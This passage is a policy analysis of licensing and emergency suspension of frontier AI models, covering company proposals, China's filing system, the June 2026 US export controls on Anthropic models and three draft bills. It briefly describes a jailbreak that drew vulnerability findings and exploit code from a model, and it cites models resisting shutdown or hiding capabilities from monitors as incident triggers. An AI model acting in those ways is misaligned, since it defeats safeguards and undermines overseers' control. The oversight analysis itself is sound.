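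Drug approval is an attractive template for AI licensing because the regulator is involved from an early stage. A new drug goes through laboratory research, trials on people, FDA review and then monitoring after it goes on sale. But a drug has a stated purpose, so a trial can measure whether it works and what harm it does, while a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test. A model can also do damage during its own trial, whereas a drug does nothing while it is in storage. Amodei estimates that drugs take seven to eight years to get through the process, which is longer than commercial chatbots have existed.

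**Aircraft.** The FAA certifies an aircraft's design and separately certifies the manufacturer's ability to make copies of it. Copying a model is trivial, so a second certificate would add little unless it covered the filters and tools around the model, which do vary. More importantly, engineers understand why wings break. They can calculate the load on a part, test it to destruction, and study the wreckage after a crash. Nobody can yet calculate whether a model will behave well in a new situation. Aviation regulation also developed in response to disasters. Congress created the FAA after a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, but AI disasters may be too harmful for society to learn that way.

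**Reactors.** Developers of nuclear plants need one approval to build and another to operate. Reactor licensing is the closest match for frontier AI, because the danger begins when the operator switches the reactor on, whether or not anyone buys the electricity. The AI equivalent would be one licence to train a model and another to use it internally. The comparison fails in part because a reactor stays in one place and changes little for decades, while a thief can carry off a model's weights on a few drives and its developer may replace it within months.

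Amodei accepts that his comparison may not last. He thinks the most powerful systems could become more like weaponizable nuclear material, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments might then need stronger measures than he now proposes.

### Two company proposals from June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both want outside testing of the most capable models, but their June proposals differ on what should happen after a bad result.

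OpenAI's blueprint would make testing by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, mandatory before public release, once the centre has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would then have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

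Khan argues that this makes "mandatory" testing close to "advisory". CAISI would have the least influence when it was busiest. If three companies submitted models in the same month and the centre could test only two, the third model would legally reach the public untested. Khan grants that publicity and later liability may be enough for most risks, but they can't undo a catastrophe. Under OpenAI's design, no official can block a company's product indefinitely, which is a merit. But the design does little to meet the aim that OpenAI's Chris Lehane set out in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), which was for federal testing to help prevent harm instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards.

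Anthropic argues in its framework that there should be a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, and offers lawmakers a set of options. In the main one, Anthropic would let an agency act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
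- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, or stop the developer from deploying further models until it had fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to seek these remedies in court, treat equally capable models alike and face quick judicial review. A draft bill that the company circulated later would require the agency to go to court, according to Tom's Hardware.

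| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | The developer, then an independent evaluator; ideally a government agency in time |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | Yes, on the listed grounds |
| What if nobody acts in time? | The developer can release | The developer can release |
| Models kept inside the company | Periodic outside assessment | Risk reports cover any that are substantially riskier than the public ones |
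| Main protection against abuse | The agency has no veto | Listed grounds, equal treatment and the courts |

The third row shows that neither proposal is a licence in the strict sense. Amodei's comparison with aviation overstates what Anthropic's framework requires. A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval to sell a new airliner, but under the framework a developer can go ahead unless someone uses the power to intervene.

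One of the optional safeguards, meant to limit officials' discretion, also has a serious drawback. It would stop the agency from acting on "its own assessment of risk". If intelligence officials knew that a model could defeat the defences of a power grid, but the evaluator had missed it, the agency might have no ground for blocking the model unless it could argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time. A law could instead let the agency present its own evidence to a judge.

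It is also unclear how far Anthropic's remedies would apply to internal use. The agency could stop "deployment", which might include internal use, since Anthropic writes elsewhere in the framework of models that a developer "deploys internally". Amodei's essay, however, refers to blocking or reversing a model's release. Congress would need to settle the question, because a company with a valuable internal model would certainly contest it.

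### China's filing system

China has had a form of pre-release approval since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. A company that offers the public an AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. This is formally a filing requirement, but in practice it works as a release licence, because companies wait for officials to accept the filing before they launch.

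The process relies on tests with pass marks. Under technical requirements from February 2024, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. They must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services.

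So a government can approve AI services in large numbers without halting its industry. Clear pass marks help, because companies can run the tests themselves before they apply. But much of the assessment concerns political and social content, and the pass marks would be far too low for catastrophic risks. If a model refused 95 percent of requests for help with a pathogen, and each attempt were independent, someone who asked 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

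The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Like a release licence anywhere else, the Chinese system therefore does not cover models that developers use only internally.

American opponents of licensing cite China as a warning. The James Madison Institute points out that Beijing can veto both the AI products citizens use and what those products say, and fears that Washington could gradually move toward similar control. This is a good reason for the law to list the permitted grounds for refusing a license and to exclude political content from them.

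### Free speech and other legal limits in the United States

An American licensing law would almost certainly be challenged in court under the First Amendment. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the parts of a model differently. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. It probably does not protect the weights, because they are instructions to a machine and nobody uses them to explain an idea to another person. Text that someone produces with a model is likely to count as that person's speech.

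The closest precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. Its creator challenged arms-export rules that required him to get a government licence before publishing the code. He won, but the appeal court distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only machines use. Model weights look more like object code. However, the decision does not bind other courts, and a model that produces language is much more expressive than an encryption program, so a developer would have a respectable argument that weights deserve the same protection as source code.

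Even if the First Amendment applied, Mark and Scher think approval regulation would probably survive as an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts allow when the procedure is fair. The Supreme Court described such a procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to ban a film and bear the burden of proof. If judges applied the same rules to AI, an agency's failure to answer could count as a refusal only for a short time. An open-ended review would therefore not fit these rules, but Anthropic's option of requiring the agency to sue would fit them well.

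To justify secrecy rules for AI research, the government would have to meet a much harder test by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Congress also has to grant the power to license, since courts do not let agencies claim sweeping new powers under vague old statutes. The statute should state when a developer becomes entitled to its licence, because the Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes an entitlement away.

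### Objections to licensing

**Licensing protects incumbents.** David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* recounts. A company's motives don't settle whether its proposal is good, but the worry about competition is reasonable. Khan describes mandatory testing and audits as a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier. High thresholds help, since a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford a safety case. Delay may hurt a new company of that size more than fees do, because an established rival has income from its older models while it waits. A fair system would test applicants in order of arrival, at public expense, and make incumbents' new models wait in the same queue.

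The most serious objection to licensing is that there is no agreed test of safety. Loss of control still has no settled measure, and Khan notes that progress towards AI that improves itself has none either. A reporting law can work without such measures because the developer simply reports what it knows, but a licensing agency has to approve or refuse. If it demands proof of safety that nobody can supply, the licensing requirement becomes a ban. If it accepts weak evidence, the licence reassures the public but means very little.

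The best reply is to base licences on what examiners can check. They can test whether a model helps with hacking or work on pathogens, inspect the security of its weights, and confirm that it cannot reach systems it does not need. For loss of control, approval could depend on these limits rather than on a judgement of the model's character. This works until a model is capable enough to get around the limits. Officials would then have to decide whether to refuse approval because of uncertainty alone, and a legislature should settle that question in advance.

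**Foreign and open-weight models are out of reach.** An American agency cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, and nobody can recall them afterwards. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals win the competition to develop and sell models. A government can keep unapproved models off its own computers, as OpenAI proposes, and could forbid domestic cloud companies to host them, but a determined criminal will still download one. A licence therefore mostly delays misuse. If open models trail the frontier by eight months, refusing a dangerous release gives defenders about that long to prepare. The objection is weaker for licences covering training and internal use, which guard against theft and accidents at companies the government can regulate.

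Mark and Scher, who favour approval regulation, consider slow agency rulemaking its largest obstacle. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and justify the final version, and its tests may be out of date by the time it finishes. Congress could write the goals and deadlines into the statute and let the agency update its technical tests through a faster process. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year in funding for CAISI, but this would not end the shortage of qualified examiners.

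Officials might abuse a licensing power, but a law with published standards, deadlines and appeals would leave them less room for favouritism, though still some, than they had in June 2026, when the United States used a kind of informal licensing. After sending Anthropic the export-control letter, the administration also pressed OpenAI later that month to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. It cites legal scholars who find this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute, and it proposes giving the job to a new expert agency.

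## The June 2026 export controls: licensing without a licensing law

The informal licensing of June 2026 began with a model that the government had already helped to test. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Friday night both were offline worldwide, and most users had to wait until 1 July to get Fable back. This is still the only full example of the US government taking a frontier model off the market and then letting it return. Officials used an export control law because Congress had never passed a law for licensing AI models.

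### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours before launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

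Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The company now needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

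Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions about his evidence, his legal authority and his criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Mythos came back before the version built for the public. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to the organisations on an attached list, or to their or Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Mythos had fewer safeguards than the public version, but it also had few users, and the government could vet them all.

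On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks proactively and address them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them in more detail. The company promised officials expanded early access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing and research. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but blocks more harmless coding requests as well.

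### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

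OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

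On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wide release. A White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted." Both statements appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but did not describe them, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*

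### How using a model came to count as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls American exports of civilian technology with military uses, usually through published rules and lists of controlled items. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that particular transactions now require a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule.

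Lutnick cited two powers. One is a BIS regulation that allows "is informed" notices when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

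To apply these powers to a chatbot, Commerce had to treat the model as controlled technology and a user's access to it as a "release" of that technology. Under the "deemed exports" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

Suppose a Canadian engineer works in Chicago on a temporary visa. If Anthropic gave her the weights of Mythos, that would probably be a deemed export to Canada, because she could run or copy the model. But when she types a question into Fable, she gets an answer without seeing the weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote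 Access Security Act to extend export controls to some remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

The government could reasonably reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained about Chinese laboratories doing this. However, the rules exclude a program's machine-readable code from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of extraction alone is therefore a weak basis for calling access a release.

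The other reply, which Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if someone needs the information in it to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This fits the danger much better, but it would most naturally support a control on those answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including for a Canadian who wanted help with a contract.

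The order's geographic reach is also hard to justify. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national except lawful permanent residents of the United States. Mayer Brown accepts that fears about foreign military intelligence services had a factual basis, but says a worldwide requirement on those grounds has no precedent.

### Why there was no hearing

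Congress exempted export controls from most of the procedure that slows ordinary rulemaking. The 2018 law exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. An older export law had a similar exemption. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, concluded that the older exemption was unnecessary and that Congress should repeal it.

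When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal sign-off, and that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review.

His answer is more convincing for the military-intelligence regulation than for the power over emerging technologies. The four House members had asked whether Commerce followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood the law to require before it identifies an emerging technology for control. If they are right, Lutnick relied partly on a power whose conditions he had not met.

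### Was the danger real?

The government feared that foreign spies or hackers could use the jailbreak to get Mythos's abilities through Fable. David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the government used export controls only because Anthropic had put keeping its consumer product online ahead of safety. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive.

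Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small, older Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw of this kind, no frontier developer could release anything.

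The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that Amazon's examples alone did not justify a worldwide shutdown. It is weaker evidence that Fable was safe, because a bypass that works on an easy task may lead to one that works on a hard task. Officials could reasonably have wanted to know more before leaving the model online. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler had named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that assesses these risks. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view accurately, the government needs to explain what else Lutnick knew.

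Some reports suggest that officials feared a China-linked group would gain access to Mythos through the jailbreak, but this claim rests on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

### Retaliation, or a licence by another name?

Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lent some support to that suspicion when he celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein also noted reports that officials had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cybersecurity abilities.

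The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weakens this theory, since OpenAI had no such quarrel with the Pentagon. The theory remains possible because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order that threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The timing explains some of the difference, because officials could not ask Anthropic to delay a model that was already public. The government has not published a standard for when it will step in, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied the same standard to both companies.

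The Center for American Progress argues that the Anthropic order, the OpenAI request and the secret testing framework together amount to de facto licensing. No single step creates a licence, but the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank worries that a president could use that influence in secret, for example by making the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee.

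The White House replies that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. Kessler's testimony makes this hard to accept and shows that the June order's process is voluntary only in a narrow legal sense. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that stayed outside the process.

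Still, the arrangement differs from a licensing system. Anthropic needed a licence between 12 and 30 June, but a developer without a letter can legally release a model whenever it likes. In some ways this is worse for companies than a real licensing system, which would give them an application to file, a standard to meet and a decision they could rely on. Anthropic had given officials access before launch and, according to its side, received their approval, but it still lost its models three days later.

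Despite the dispute, there is some agreement that the executive branch should have some power of this kind. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but it wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. While complying with the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in statute. Kessler was less interested in new rules, telling the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

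### Judging the procedure

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding order with penalties | Request |
| Notice | 90 minutes, three days after release | Talks before release |
| Evidence given to the company | Verbal account of a jailbreak at first | Not public |
| Who kept access | Nobody at first; listed organisations regained Mythos on 26 June | Partners known to the government |
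| Conditions for ending it | None in the order; general commitments at the end | None made public |
| Time under restriction | 18 days | 13 days |
| Review in court | One customer sued, then dropped the case | No order to challenge |

The letter's main advantage was speed. The government got a model offline within hours, restored access for trusted defenders after two weeks and lifted the restriction four days later. An ordinary rulemaking would have taken months. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, speed would have mattered more than anything else on the list.

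The order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality within the 90-minute deadline, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. That data might let it keep American customers online next time, though many of them would dislike having to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot. But a longer deadline would also have given attackers more time, so it matters whether officials had already asked Anthropic to act, as Sacks claims. The House members asked Lutnick when the government first raised its concerns and whether it had sought a voluntary fix.

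Lutnick named a legal risk, diversion to foreign military intelligence, but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak on the day it shut the models down. A company can't fix a fault quickly if it first has to work out what the fault is. The government could have given Anthropic a confidential technical report without helping any attacker.

The order was clearly too broad in covering Mythos as well as Fable. The jailbreak bypassed Fable's safeguards, but Mythos had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to selected partners. Those partners lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems before criminals did. The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks. As Rozenshtein warned, barring foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

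The order imposed the restriction "until further notice" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but set no test for the models to pass. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Other developers could learn very little from that about how to avoid the same treatment.

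The government also gained a lot of bargaining power because the order didn't say what would end it. Anthropic's latest valuation was above $900 billion, it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and its best product was off the market. The order was about one bypass, but it ended with commitments covering models that did not yet exist. Those commitments may well be good. But an official who can hold a product back without saying what would release it can ask for almost anything, and a less scrupulous official could demand political favours.

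Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Courts may hear a claim that an agency exceeded its statute even when the usual rules of review do not apply, so the case might have settled whether access to a model is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the controls ended. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can rule on it, and Commerce can use the same disputed reading of the law again.

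Foreign customers have to plan for the possibility that Washington will cut off their access. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Customers abroad that switch to Chinese or open-weight models for this reason also fall further outside American safety rules.

### Changes since August

The Commerce Department has since changed the export rules on AI, but it has not written a rule for access to models. In November, BIS issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule requires licences for hardware going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, among others. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

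The same rule removed model weights from the export control list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the Biden administration had added them in January 2025 as part of a wider rule, which the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. Weights fitted export law better than any other part of a model. BIS can still try to control a model by private letter, but developers can no longer check a published entry to see which weights need a licence.

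Even the chip rule may go beyond what Congress has authorised. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, and that the bill is still not law. But the chip companies at least got a public text, a numerical threshold and a chance to object. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

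## Emergency orders: suspending a model and lifting the suspension

An emergency order is a binding, temporary order to restrict or suspend a model. It suits a danger that officials discover suddenly and the developer may be able to fix within days or weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used an export-control letter for this purpose in June 2026, and that Anthropic cut off every customer to comply.

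A law written for emergencies can settle in advance who may suspend a model, on what evidence and for how long, and what the developer must do to end the suspension. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* similarly recommends that Commerce publish criteria for restricting a deployed model, including a severity threshold, and that Congress write them into statute.

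Three American proposals would create such a power, but none is law:

- **The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925)** went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The changes described by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, concern state laws, incident reports, and AI that helps to build its successors.
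- **The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917)** is in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Its author, Ted Lieu, joins the Democratic leadership in January but wants it passed before then. The Republican Brett Guthrie has also backed the idea of a kill switch, as MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports.
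- **The AEGIS Act** is Anthropic's own draft. The company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers.

### The FRONTIER Act: 45 days, then 90

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover development and internal use as well as release, and it would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The Secretary could restrict only part of what a company does, for example by barring anonymous users from a model's hacking abilities or keeping the model offline until a particular safeguard works.

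1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary can act on a preliminary determination, before assembling a full case. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect when the developer receives it.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
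3. **Final order.** While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final one, which needs a written finding with facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.
4. **Lifting the order.** Every order must state the criteria for ending it and describe any fix that would be enough. The Secretary must lift the order when the developer meets those criteria or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days.

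A provisional order lapses after 45 days or 7 days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If the developer asks for a hearing and the Secretary never decides, there can be no final order and the suspension ends. This rule is good because it makes official delay count against the government. The Secretary cannot extend the suspension with a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

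The bill is weaker on access to the courts. Until there is a final order, a court can hear only constitutional challenges. If a provisional order lapses or the Secretary lifts it before then, no judge will decide whether the evidence was good enough. An 18-day suspension like the one in June could therefore still begin and end without that review. The hearing is some protection, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses would run it.

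After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge decides otherwise. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or unlawful, which gives the Secretary wide discretion. The Secretary can renew the order without limit, so a power meant for emergencies could keep a model offline for years, 90 days at a time. But the Secretary would have to publish each renewal, with any necessary redactions, and send it to Congress within three days.

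Read literally, the bill's requirement that a catastrophic risk be "imminent" adds almost nothing. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Such a risk can be "present" today even if the harm is years away. Congress could fix this by requiring the harm itself to be close.

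Before making a finding, the Secretary must also apply any assessment methods the department has published. That should make findings more consistent, but a Secretary can avoid the duty by never publishing any methods.

The Office of Rep. Trahan describes section 8 as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order made any other way. This would prevent some improvised shutdowns, but this protection depends on the reason the government gives. The June letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could cite the same danger in another export-control letter and argue that section 8 does not apply.

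### The AI Kill Switch Act: orders after an incident

A suspension works only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). A company would need the ability to cut off a single account as well as the whole system. This duty would be worth having whichever bill gave the government the power to issue orders.

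Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue emergency orders, acting through the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, and must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. The incident need not have hurt anyone. For example, it would qualify if a model resisted a lawful shutdown or hid a capability from its monitors outside a test.

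The response has to be proportionate to the incident. The bill also asks the Secretary to consider requiring companies to build in a range of controls:

- slowing the model down or giving it less computing power
- disabling one capability
- moving services to a backup or an earlier version
- suspending the model or shutting it down.

These controls are meant for use when there is a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary cannot order a company to use them until an incident has happened. If officials saw an incident coming, they could therefore only ask the company to use the controls, even though the bill could have made it prepare for that danger.

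A company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the order stays in force while the department considers the petition. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the petition counts as refused, whereas under the FRONTIER Act silence after a hearing request eventually ends the suspension. The company can also go to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. It could do this on the first day, and so reach a judge much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act.

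But the order has no expiry date, and the Secretary does not have to say what would end it. After the 60 days, a company that has fixed its model has no stated right to a new decision. This is a serious omission, but Congress could correct it by copying the FRONTIER Act's rules on expiry and lifting.

Broadband Breakfast links the bill to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill. But the breach began during a test, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The printed text is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure, which may explain why it fits the breach poorly. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, but the text is arguably broader because it defines a covered system by the cost of its computing. A company that qualifies through its commercial products might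 therefore have to obey an order about an internal model.

### Anthropic's draft: only a judge can suspend

Anthropic's draft would move the decision from officials to a judge. If the Commerce Department found an imminent risk, it would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other federal agency or officer could halt the model's development, release or internal use. As reported, that prohibition applies whatever the government's reason, so it might do more than section 8 of the FRONTIER Act to prevent a repeat of June.

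Anthropic's wish for a judge to review a suspension first is understandable after what happened in June. A judge has no commercial stake in the decision and no quarrel with the company, and would make the government produce evidence before customers lost access. But few judges know much about frontier models, and the best evidence may be classified. A developer with good lawyers might also prolong the case while the danger grew.

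In urgent cases, though, federal courts issue temporary restraining orders, sometimes within hours and without hearing the other side. These orders normally last up to 14 days. If the AEGIS Act allowed the same procedure, requiring a judge's approval would barely delay most suspensions. A reasonable compromise might let Commerce suspend a model on its own authority for three days and require a judge's approval to continue. That would be fast enough for a real emergency and would avoid the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary judicial review.

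Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports. One weakness is its narrow list of dangers. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the draft, a judge could suspend a model that helps to make anthrax but not one that helps to make nerve gas, a distinction that is hard to justify.

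### The same danger under all three texts

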